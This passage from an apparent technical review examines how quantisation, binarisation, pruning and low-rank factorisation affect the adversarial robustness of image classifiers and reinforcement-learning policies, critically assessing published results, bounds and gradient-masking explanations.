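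### Small changes vanish, larger ones grow

Suppose a network stores activations between 0 and 1 in 4 bits. The 16 levels are 0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1, spaced 0.067 apart, and the rounding boundary between 7/15 and 8/15 is 0.5. An attack lowers two activations by 8/255, or 0.031.

| Activation | Rounded | After the attack | Rounded | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 8/15 | 0.509 | 8/15 | 0 |
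| 0.52 | 8/15 | 0.489 | 7/15 | 0.067 |

For the first activation the attack vanishes. For the second, which started closer to the boundary, the change more than doubles.

If activations were spread evenly over the range, 47% of them would cross a boundary. Each would jump by 0.067, so the average change would still be 0.031, but concentrated in fewer, larger jumps. The Euclidean size of the total change would grow by 46%, because that measure gives large jumps more weight. Rounding can therefore remove more than it adds only if most activations sit well away from a boundary, for example because many are close to zero.

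Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, using 128 test images from CIFAR-10. They compared the first layer's activations for clean and adversarial versions of each image, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding shrank the difference only for budgets up to about 3/255, and enlarged it at the usual budget of 8/255.

The problem gets worse in later layers, because each layer can magnify the change it receives before rounding it again. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification. The table shows the change they measured in VGG-16, another image classifier, as a fraction of the size of the unaltered activations.

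| | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Layer 7 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Layer 13 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

At full precision, the change that an attack causes in the network's activations stops growing around layer 7. With 6 bits or fewer, it keeps growing until it is larger than the activations. With 8 bits, the usual choice for microcontrollers, it stays close to its full-precision size.

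Accuracy on clean images does not reveal this. Storing activations in 5 bits hardly affected clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255 by about 25 percentage points for VGG-16 and about 9 for the Wide ResNet.

These experiments rounded activations and left the weights at full precision. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) extends the idea to weights. If rounding changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW times the layer's input, and the largest singular value of ΔW limits the size of that shift. This shift is present even on clean inputs, and later layers can magnify it just as they can magnify the attacker's change.

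### Limiting how much each layer magnifies

The remedy that Lin and colleagues proposed, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep changes too small to cross many boundaries. It relies on the fact that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{l} \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_l),$$

where φ_l is the function that layer *l* computes. If each of 28 layers can magnify a change by up to 1.2, the limit for the whole network is about 165. If no layer's constant exceeds one, a change cannot grow at all.

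For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is W's largest singular value. Computing singular values throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues added a cheaper penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^T W_l - I\|^2.$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, every singular value of W is one.

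The penalty pushes the Lipschitz constants towards one but doesn't guarantee that they stay at or below it. The product rule also doesn't cover rounding, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Values of 0.4999 and 0.5001 differ by 0.0002, but after 4-bit rounding they differ by 0.067. The method can make such jumps rarer but cannot rule them out.

The next table gives accuracy for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with FGSM at 8/255 and β = 0.001.

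| Activations | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

With the penalty, the rounded networks did slightly better than the full-precision one, by at most 2.7 points. Most of the gain came from the penalty itself, which added almost 10 points at full precision. The penalty also restored the clean accuracy of the 1-bit network, probably because it kept activations within the range the rounding could represent.

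A stronger attack removed nearly all the protection. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, an ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy and a 1-bit network with the penalty kept 4%. The method helped more when combined with PGD adversarial training, raising accuracy under attack from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%.

Lin and colleagues saw no sign of gradient masking and wrote that their method consistently improved resistance to transfer attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results are mixed. The method lowered accuracy under transferred PGD examples at 8/255 from 64% to 50% without adversarial training, and raised it from 83% to 86% with PGD training. Some of the FGSM gain in the table may therefore reflect less useful gradients rather than real robustness.

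### Why binarised networks looked robust

Binarisation is the extreme case of quantisation, in which each weight, and often each activation, is either +1 or −1. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) tested such networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, the largest binarised network kept 89% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 74% for a full-precision network of the same shape. At a budget of 0.3, the accuracies were 78% and 17%.

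The order reversed when Galloway and colleagues built the FGSM examples on a substitute network. At a budget of 0.3, the binarised network kept 39% accuracy and the full-precision network 73%. The attack did far more damage to the binarised network without access to its gradients than with it, which is a symptom of gradient masking.

One reason rounding can weaken gradient attacks is that its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the discrete structure of binarised networks weakens these attacks.

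Attackers can work around this obstacle the way engineers usually do in training, by ignoring the rounding step when they compute gradients. This method is called the straight-through estimator. Athalye and colleagues proposed using it in attacks, and Lin and colleagues did so in their tests.

Galloway and colleagues found another cause in the size of the raw class scores, which were about four times as large in their binarised network as in a full-precision one. Large scores can make the gradient of the loss vanish, as in the ballot-reading networks. When the researchers added a small learned scaling factor inside the binarised network, its accuracy under white-box FGSM at a budget of 0.3 fell from 78% to 16%, about the same as at full precision.

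Gupta and Ajanthan tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020). Their attack rescales the class scores before computing the gradient, without changing the network's decisions. The table compares it with ordinary 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under adapted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binarised weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
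| VGG-16, binarised weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binarised weights and activations | 78.01% | at most 0.02% |

Almost none of the apparent robustness was real. Even the networks with full-precision activations showed this false robustness, although their outputs vary smoothly with the input. Oversized scores can therefore cause masking in a quantised network even when its activations are not rounded.

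Adversarial training gave binarised networks real robustness, but less than it gave full-precision ones. Under the strongest attacks Gupta and Ajanthan tried, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with binarised weights kept 39% to 42% accuracy, compared with 47% at full precision. They also found that binarisation does not always cause masking. Binarised networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors. Ordinary PGD broke these networks completely.

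*BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, still reported a favourable result for binarisation. It compared binarised, pruned and distilled versions of two ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, and counted a network as broken once its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Under PGD with a small budget of 2/255, the larger original and its pruned versions broke within ten steps. One binarised version, which took up 0.11 MB instead of 3.4 MB, never broke, though its clean accuracy was 83.2%, against 93.9% for the original.

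Vemparala and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to binarised networks. They acknowledged that the way such networks are trained makes white-box attacks harder, so gradient masking could explain the PGD result. C&W, which does not use the cross-entropy loss, broke every network they tested.

Their evidence from two attacks that use no gradients, a local search over pixels and an evolutionary search, is harder to dismiss. Binarised networks also did better than the others under these attacks. But rounding can hinder a search as well, because a trial change that crosses no rounding boundary leaves the output the same and gives no information about which direction to search.

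In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a single design choice made a large difference to white-box accuracy. They re-created an earlier defence that passes activations through tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function, before rounding them to 2 bits. With adversarial training, the defended network kept 71% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 62% under transferred examples, while a full-precision network kept 51% and 66%. When they replaced tanh with a clipped linear function, the defended network's white-box accuracy fell to 49%, slightly below full precision.

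### A benchmark with very small budgets

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, ran a much larger comparison on ImageNet, covering four network designs, three methods of quantisation-aware training and four bit widths. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 with one of the methods, DoReFa. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, but the "any attack" row also includes attacks limited by the total change to the image.

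| | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| PGD | 26.6% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Any attack, including AutoAttack | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Natural corruptions | 23.3% | 30.9% | 31.8% | 31.7% | 32.8% |

Fewer bits seem to help here. This result and the apparently opposite one from Lin and colleagues could both be right, because the budget here is only a sixteenth of the usual 8/255, well inside the range where they saw rounding shrink the attacker's change. At the larger budgets that Xiao and colleagues tried, accuracy fell to almost zero whatever the number of bits.

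The size of the benefit is uncertain even at 0.5/255. The 2-bit network led full precision by 12.7 points under PGD, but by only 4.3 when Xiao and colleagues counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, which guards against some masking, but none of the attacks was designed for rounded networks. At 8 bits, robustness was practically the same as at full precision.

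Natural corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, by contrast, hurt the 2-bit network more than the full-precision network. The 2-bit network lost 63% of its clean accuracy, and the full-precision network lost 54%. These corruptions usually change pixels by far more than 0.5/255, so the result is consistent with the explanation that rounding helps only against very small changes.

### Jacobian regularisation in tiny networks

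Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to combine extreme quantisation with a defence related to the Lipschitz penalty. A network's Jacobian is the table of slopes that shows how fast each output changes with each input. Jacobian regularisation adds the sum of the squares of these slopes to the loss:

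$$L_{joint} = L + \lambda \sum_{k}\sum_{d} \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2,$$

where z_k is the score for class *k*, x_d is input value *d* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours networks whose scores change slowly near the training examples. The Lipschitz penalty acts on the weights and so aims to limit magnification for every input, whereas this one acts only on slopes at particular inputs.

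Zakariyya and colleagues did not add this term to their loss, arguing that QKeras, a software library for quantisation-aware training, already applies it layer by layer because it computes each layer's Jacobian during backpropagation. This argument is weak because computing a Jacobian does not make it smaller. Ordinary training computes the same Jacobians to update the weights, so by the same reasoning the full-precision version of their network would also have the defence, yet they describe it as undefended.

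Most of the network's compression comes from restricting weights to −1, 0 or +1, which reduces its size from about 4.5 MB to 410 kB, small enough for a microcontroller. During training, the software rounds a random share of the weights and gradually increases that share until it has rounded them all. The resulting network reached 75.6% clean accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, or 80.6% with distillation, compared with 75.2% at full precision. The 8-bit version reached only 33.8%, far below the 2-bit version's 62.9%, so the training settings probably suited some versions much better than others.

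A standard ResNet for microcontrollers generally did better than the new network on CIFAR-10, with and without attacks. On photographs of house numbers, the new network without distillation did better than the ResNet under FGSM, PGD and Square Attack but worse under three other attacks. On spoken commands, it beat the standard model under most attacks.

Zakariyya and colleagues also report that their distilled network clearly beat an earlier quantised network, QUANOS, under FGSM and PGD. This comparison is less convincing than their other tests, which included C&W, an attack that also works on distilled networks. Distillation at a high temperature can mask a network's gradients, which weakens both FGSM and PGD. The PGD attack also had budgets of up to 32/255 but took only seven steps of 2/255. These steps can move a pixel at most 14/255 from its starting point, so the attack could not fully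 use the larger budgets.

### Attacks on 8-bit microcontroller models

Most microcontroller models use 8 bits, and error amplification is slight at that precision. The 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues reported that 8-bit models were generally more robust to four attacks than full-precision models. *Breaking TinyML*, which has the same lead author, challenges that conclusion.

The 2026 experiments targeted a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 from MLPerf Tiny, a standard set of benchmarks for microcontrollers. The attacker could see the device's predicted class but not its probabilities. Huckelberry and colleagues trained a full-precision substitute to imitate the device, built adversarial examples on the substitute and transferred them to the device. The substitute agreed with the device on about 83% of images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The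 first four rows are earlier results that Huckelberry and colleagues used for comparison.

| Attack | Information from the model | Loss, 8-bit | Loss, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Class probabilities | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, limit per pixel value | Class probabilities | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack | Predicted class | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Predicted class | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| PGD on a substitute | Predicted class | 47.3 | 44.6 |

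The 8-bit model looks almost immune in the first two rows. ZOO estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output probabilities change, and rounding can erase the effect of those changes. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA start with a large change and then reduce it. They fooled both models but needed larger changes for the 8-bit one, so those rows do not show which model is more robust.

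The last row is the fairest comparison because the attacker had the same budget, 8/255, against both models. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit model and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the full-precision model. The two were about equally vulnerable, which suggests that rounding had mainly defeated particular attacks.

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures do not support this, since the attack did nearly as much damage at full precision. Quantisation mainly changes how well the competing attacks work. Huckelberry and colleagues also say that zero and undefined gradients have prevented white-box tests of quantised networks, but the straight-through estimator has allowed such tests for years.

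The attack was much less effective on a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person. It lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by at most 12.7 points and the full-precision model's by at most 12.1. A version of Square Attack that limits the total change to the image lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 26.4 points, but it needs class probabilities, which few real devices output.

Imitating a device required 50,000 queries, which took between half an hour and 3.4 hours depending on the board and the task. An attacker needs to do this only once per model and can then produce adversarial examples against every device that runs it. Many of those devices are hard or impossible to update.

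## Why a compressible network has a few very sensitive directions

Pruning and low-rank factorisation carry a different risk from rounding, because they work best on a network that already relies on a few strong components. According to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), an attacker can exploit those components. A network that would be easy to prune therefore has this weakness even if nobody prunes it.

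### Two kinds of compressibility

A list of numbers is compressible if a few of them account for nearly all of the total. Let θ be the list, and let θₖ be the same list with everything except its *k* largest entries set to zero. The share of the total that lies outside those *k* entries is

$$r = \frac{\|\theta - \theta_k\|_1}{\|\theta\|_1},$$

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. (Barsbey and colleagues write ε for this share, but ε usually means the perturbation budget.) The smaller *r* is for a given *k*, the more compressible the list.

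A second number, the spread β, measures how uneven the *k* largest entries are. It is defined so that the *k*-th largest entry is (1 − β) times the largest. With *k* = 2, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have *r* = 0.14, because the entries outside the top two sum to 2 out of a total of 14. But β is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

Neuron compressibility applies this measure to the sums of absolute weights in each neuron's row. If a few rows dominate, an engineer can delete the other neurons with little effect. Spectral compressibility applies the same measure to the layer's singular values. If a few of those dominate, two thin matrices can replace the layer.

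### How concentration makes a layer more sensitive

A layer's operator norm is the Lipschitz constant of that layer alone. Its value depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the attacker may shift every input by the same small amount, the norm equals the largest row sum. In the three-neuron layer from the pruning example, that sum is 1.82, so shifting each input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves neuron 3 by 0.0182. If size means Euclidean length, the norm is the largest singular value, as in Defensive Quantization.

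The Frobenius norm measures a layer's overall scale. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For a given Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared singular values is therefore fixed, so increasing one singular value leaves less of that sum for the others.

Singular value decomposition shows what an attacker gains from an uneven division. It writes the effect of a weight matrix W on a change *a* as

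$$Wa = \sigma_1 u_1 (v_1^\top a) + \sigma_2 u_2 (v_2^\top a) + \dots,$$

where each v is a direction in the input, each u is a direction in the output, and σ is the factor that connects them. The product v₁ᵀa measures how well the change lines up with v₁. A change of length 1 that points exactly along v₁ comes out with length σ₁.

Suppose two layers each have four inputs, four outputs and a Frobenius norm of 2. The first has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), so it preserves the length of every change. The second has (2, 0, 0, 0), so it doubles a change along its one strong direction and erases everything else. If an image has length 10 and is spread evenly over the four input directions, the second layer's output for it also has length 10. But the layer doubles an attacker's change of length 1 along the strong direction, so the change grows from 10% of the image's length to 20%.

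If we stack two copies of each layer with nothing nonlinear in between, the even pair still multiplies the size of a change by at most 1. The concentrated pair multiplies it by 4 if the first copy's strong output direction lines up with the second copy's strong input direction. The same compounding amplifies errors in quantised networks. If the two directions are perpendicular, the second copy erases both the change and the image, so a network that works must have some alignment between its layers.

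### The bound and its slack

For a layer with *h* inputs and *h* outputs, the spectral part of the main theorem states that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

Here ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, *k* is the number of dominant singular values, *r* is the share of the total of all singular values that lies outside those *k*, and β is the spread among the *k*. The bound rises when fewer singular values dominate, when the dominant ones make up a larger share of the total, or when they are less even.

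The proof has three steps. The *k* largest singular values add up to at least *k* times the smallest of them, which is k(1 − β)σ₁. They also add up to (1 − r) times the sum of all the singular values. The sum of all *h* singular values is at most √h times the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The table compares the bound with the true norm for three layers of Frobenius norm 2. In each, *r* and β are zero.

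| Singular values | *k* | Upper bound | True norm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The upper bound is exact for the even layer and twice the true value for the most concentrated one. For two aligned copies of the concentrated layer, the bound is 16 and the true value is 4. The overestimate comes from the third step, which is exact only when all the singular values are equal. For a layer with one nonzero singular value, the bound is too high by a factor of √h, or 20 for a layer 400 neurons wide. The Frobenius norm is then a tighter bound, since the largest singular value can't exceed it.

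A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the norm itself rises. The lower bound in the last column, which Barsbey and colleagues give in an appendix, is better support for their argument:

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-hr^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F.$$

If a layer's weight matrix *W* has only *k* nonzero singular values, the largest must be at least ‖W‖_F/√k. So if the layer's overall scale, ‖W‖_F, stays the same, concentrating it in fewer directions forces at least one of them to become more sensitive. This holds for a single layer, but the sensitivity of the whole network also depends on how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers align. The researchers account for this with a correction factor of at most 1 between each layer and the next.

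Multiplying the layer bounds and the correction factors gives a limit L̂ on the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final classifier. With two classes, the average loss under attack is at most the clean loss plus δ × L̂ × ‖C‖, where δ is the budget and ‖C‖ is the length of the final classifier's weight vector. Barsbey and colleagues tested this limit on small networks that told the digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying the rank of the two hidden layers. The correlation between the limit and the measured gap in loss was 0.947, although the limit was about ten times too high. It can therefore rank these networks by vulnerability, but it is too loose to be a good guarantee for any one of them. The networks differed only in rank, so the result doesn't show whether the limit can rank networks with different designs.

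### Attacks find the strong directions

The cleanest experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST. Its training loss included a nuclear norm penalty, the sum of the singular values, which favours solutions with only a few large singular values. Because this penalty also shrinks the weights overall, the layer was rescaled to a constant Frobenius norm after every update. With a stronger penalty, the network tolerated more spectral pruning, but its robust accuracy fell sharply.

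The attacks also behaved as the theory predicts. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, the researchers measured how well 100 adversarial changes lined up with the 20 strongest directions. The changes used all 20 against an ordinary network but concentrated on a few against the compressible one. On one image, PGD settled on the strongest direction within six steps. A black-box attack, which sees only the class scores and estimates the gradient from random trial changes, also found the vulnerable directions after about 200 steps, so hiding the weights slows an attacker down but doesn't remove the weakness.

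The decline in robustness also appeared in larger networks. To increase neuron compressibility, Barsbey and colleagues used versions of the group lasso, a penalty on the size of whole rows or filters that pushes the weaker ones towards zero. To increase spectral compressibility, they built the layers from thin matrices of varying rank. Both methods lowered robust accuracy in a fully connected network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and in two other designs on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. In the ResNet-18 and one of the other two designs, robustness rose slightly at the mildest penalty before it fell.

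Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since masking would make the compressible networks look more robust. The main attack was the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, and the ResNet-18 results had the same pattern under the full AutoAttack and under Square Attack. For networks without adversarial training, the perturbation budget was 2/255, because at 8/255 nearly all of them fail completely and the differences between them disappear.

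The next table covers two transformers, a newer type of image network. The researchers fine-tuned both with the group penalty after ordinary pretraining. ViT classified CIFAR-10 images, and Swin classified house numbers.

| Strength of penalty | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, clean accuracy | 92.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
| ViT, robust accuracy | 38.3% | 36.9% | 21.9% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
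| Swin, clean accuracy | 88.9% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Swin, robust accuracy | 38.4% | 35.7% | 32.6% | 15.5% | 8.3% |

These networks were all unpruned. At the strongest penalty, Swin lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy but 30 points of robust accuracy, so an engineer who checked only clean accuracy would see almost no difference between the first and last columns.

Fine-tuning alone also weakened CLIP, a widely reused model that matches images with text. The researchers fine-tuned it with the penalty on captioned photographs, then tested it on classifying ImageNet pictures without training it on the ImageNet labels. Robust accuracy again fell as the penalty rose.

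Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but networks with stronger penalties still did worse than those with weaker ones, this time at the full budget of 8/255. The effect also carried over to a new task. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The networks that had been more compressible on CIFAR-100 were less robust on CIFAR-10. A developer who builds on someone else's compressible model can therefore inherit its weakness.

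### One change that fools many images

A universal adversarial example is a single change that makes a network misclassify many different images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea and attributed the effect to class boundaries that face in similar directions near different images, so that a step in one of those directions crosses many boundaries. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Khrulkov and Oseledets built such changes from the directions that a network's hidden layers magnify most. Using only 64 images, they found changes that fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

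If compressibility creates a few strong directions that affect every input, it should make universal adversarial examples easier to find. Making all the weights larger also raises the Lipschitz constant, but it should not have this effect. Barsbey and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Increasing the Frobenius norm without any penalty made networks less robust only to ordinary adversarial examples, each built for one image. Increasing compressibility at a constant Frobenius norm made them less robust to both ordinary and universal examples.

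In the reverse test, training against universal adversarial examples made the dominant filters much more even in size than training against ordinary ones did. This is some of the paper's best evidence for the mechanism, because a general loss of robustness would not explain why scale and structure have different effects.

### What happens when the pruning starts

Most of these experiments compare networks of the same size that differ in compressibility. To see what pruning adds, the researchers removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one ordinary and one compressible. Before pruning, the ordinary network had higher clean and robust accuracy. It lost both quickly as pruning went on, while the compressible network kept considerably more of its accuracy. No pruned network matched the full-size ordinary network. An engineer who has to prune heavily may therefore do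 better with the compressible network.

Two changes suggested by the theory improved both accuracies after pruning. First, the researchers removed filters until every layer had lost about the same share *r* of its total, because removing the same fraction of filters everywhere can cripple a layer in which most filters matter. Second, they penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training, which evens out the dominant filters without making the network harder to prune.

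In a separate experiment, discouraging the strong directions of neighbouring layers from lining up also helped. HARP and another robust pruning method kept operator norms down as well, although this is not a stated aim of either method.

### A proof that pruning cannot hurt

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network (the policy) learns by trial and error to control something, here a simulated robot. The attacker slightly alters what the policy observes, and the damage is the reward that the robot loses. Their theorem limits this damage:

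$$\max_s \big\{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big\} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon.$$

V(s) is the expected reward from state *s* without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is the expected reward under the worst possible attack. The constants α and *c* depend on the task and the type of policy, and ε is the budget. L̃ replaces the Lipschitz constant. It is the product of the activation functions' constants, which pruning does not change, and one number per layer. That number is the smaller of the layer's Frobenius norm and the square root of the product of its largest row sum and largest column sum. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these quantities, so unstructured pruning cannot make the guarantee worse.

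The proof is sound, but it concerns the guarantee and not the policy's actual sensitivity, which pruning can increase. A layer of two neurons is enough to show this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pruning the −1 lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.73, which improves the guarantee. But the largest singular value rises from 1.41 to 1.62, so the layer can magnify a change more than before. A policy with every weight pruned has a perfect guarantee because its output does not depend on its observations. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that a sharper, local version need not improve with pruning. Even so, their title and their claim that pruning "never makes the policy less robust" overstate what the theorem proves.

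Their experiments do show gains from pruning policies during training, across three simulated robots and four pruning methods. At the best sparsity for each combination of robot and method, 11 of the 12 pruned policies earned 1.13 to 1.37 times as much reward under attack as the unpruned policy, and the twelfth earned 0.90 times as much. However, choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results overstates the benefit of pruning. Some of the pruned policies also earned more without an attack, so they may have been better policies overall. The best sparsity ranged from 30% to 90%. For a two-legged walking robot, the researchers say robustness collapses beyond 50% sparsity, but they also list 70% as the best level for two of the four methods.

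### Helpful at first, harmful later

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that moderate unstructured pruning improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but that extreme pruning reduces robustness by raising the condition number, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest. A layer with a high condition number magnifies some directions far more than others. If pruning sets every weight in a row or column of a square weight matrix to zero, the smallest singular value becomes zero and the condition number becomes infinite.

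Their theorem connecting the two quantities adds little. It states that

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and κ is the condition number. For the single linear layer in their proof, L is at most 2‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 1. A condition number is never below 1, so the inequality always holds and cannot force κ to rise as pruning shrinks ‖W‖.

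Feng and colleagues added a penalty on each layer's Frobenius norm while training sparse Wide ResNets adversarially on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, raising sparsity from 90% to 95% lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 45.6%. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 53.5%. The researchers present the penalty as a limit on the condition number, but it acts directly only on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight in a layer reduces the penalty without changing the condition number. The result is therefore stronger evidence that controlling scale helps very sparse networks than that the condition number caused their fragility.

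The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is weaker. Under PGD, the robust accuracy of the paper's method rose from 68.68% without pruning to 72.76% at 90% sparsity, while the two competing methods lost accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper reports only 57.63% for its method on the same kind of network and dataset at the same sparsity, and it doesn't explain the difference.

### Whether the results conflict

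The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about scale. Removing three of the singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which is highly compressible. The largest singular value is still 1, but the Frobenius norm has fallen from 2 to 1. Restoring the Frobenius norm gives (2, 0, 0, 0), which is twice as sensitive. Pedley and colleagues' result applies to removing weights and leaving the rest unchanged, whereas the bound from Barsbey and colleagues separates the effect of structure from that of scale.

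The type of pruning also affects sensitivity. A neuron with four weights of 0.5 has the same sum of squares as a neuron with a single weight of 1, but shifting every input by 0.01 moves the first by 0.02 and the second by only 0.01. Zeros scattered within each neuron's row of weights can therefore reduce sensitivity, while a few dominant rows increase it. Consistent with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty on single weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility, though not from spectral compressibility. The theorem for reinforcement learning covers only the removal of single weights, and the paper leaves structured pruning to future work.

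Smaller weights do not always make a network more robust. Halving every weight and bias in a classifier's last layer halves the network's Lipschitz constant without changing any of its decisions. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) shows that any constraint that reduces a linear step's largest singular value lowers the limit on how far the output can move. But attacks get harder only if the gaps between class scores shrink proportionally less than that limit.

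Engineers usually train a pruned network further, and the remaining weights can grow to make up for the missing ones. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned networks after structured pruning, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy. A standard group lasso both shrinks the weights and concentrates them. As its penalty grew, robustness first rose slightly and then fell, as one would expect if the benefit of smaller weights came first and the harm from concentration later outweighed it.

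The same tension may explain some favourable results for low-rank networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which nuclear norm regularisation substantially improved robustness, the reverse of the MNIST result. This penalty also shrinks the weights unless the experimenter prevents it. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found that language models often lost less accuracy on adversarial text after low-rank factorisation, though results varied with the method. This evidence is weaker because they used a ready-made set of adversarial texts instead of attacking the compressed models directly. They also measured the drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for a model with lower initial accuracy.

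In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) had already found that the condition numbers of low-rank layers grew rapidly during training. They attributed this to singular values growing very large to compensate for the missing parameters. As a partial remedy, their method forces the remaining singular values of each layer into a narrow band, which keeps the spread β used above close to zero. The table gives their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a budget of about 1.5/255.

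| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, full rank | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Three ordinary low-rank methods | 50% | 83.7–90.0% | 32.3–38.6% |
| Nearly equal singular values | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Three ordinary low-rank methods | 80% | 84.4–88.5% | 28.8–32.3% |
| Equal singular values | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

With half the parameters removed, the constrained network had better clean accuracy and robustness than the full-rank one. With 80% removed, it kept nearly all its clean accuracy but was less robust than the full-rank network. This would be expected if having fewer singular values increases sensitivity even when they are perfectly balanced. The gain at 50% is provisional because the only attack tested was FGSM with a small perturbation budget.

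## Attacks that transfer between a compressed model and its original

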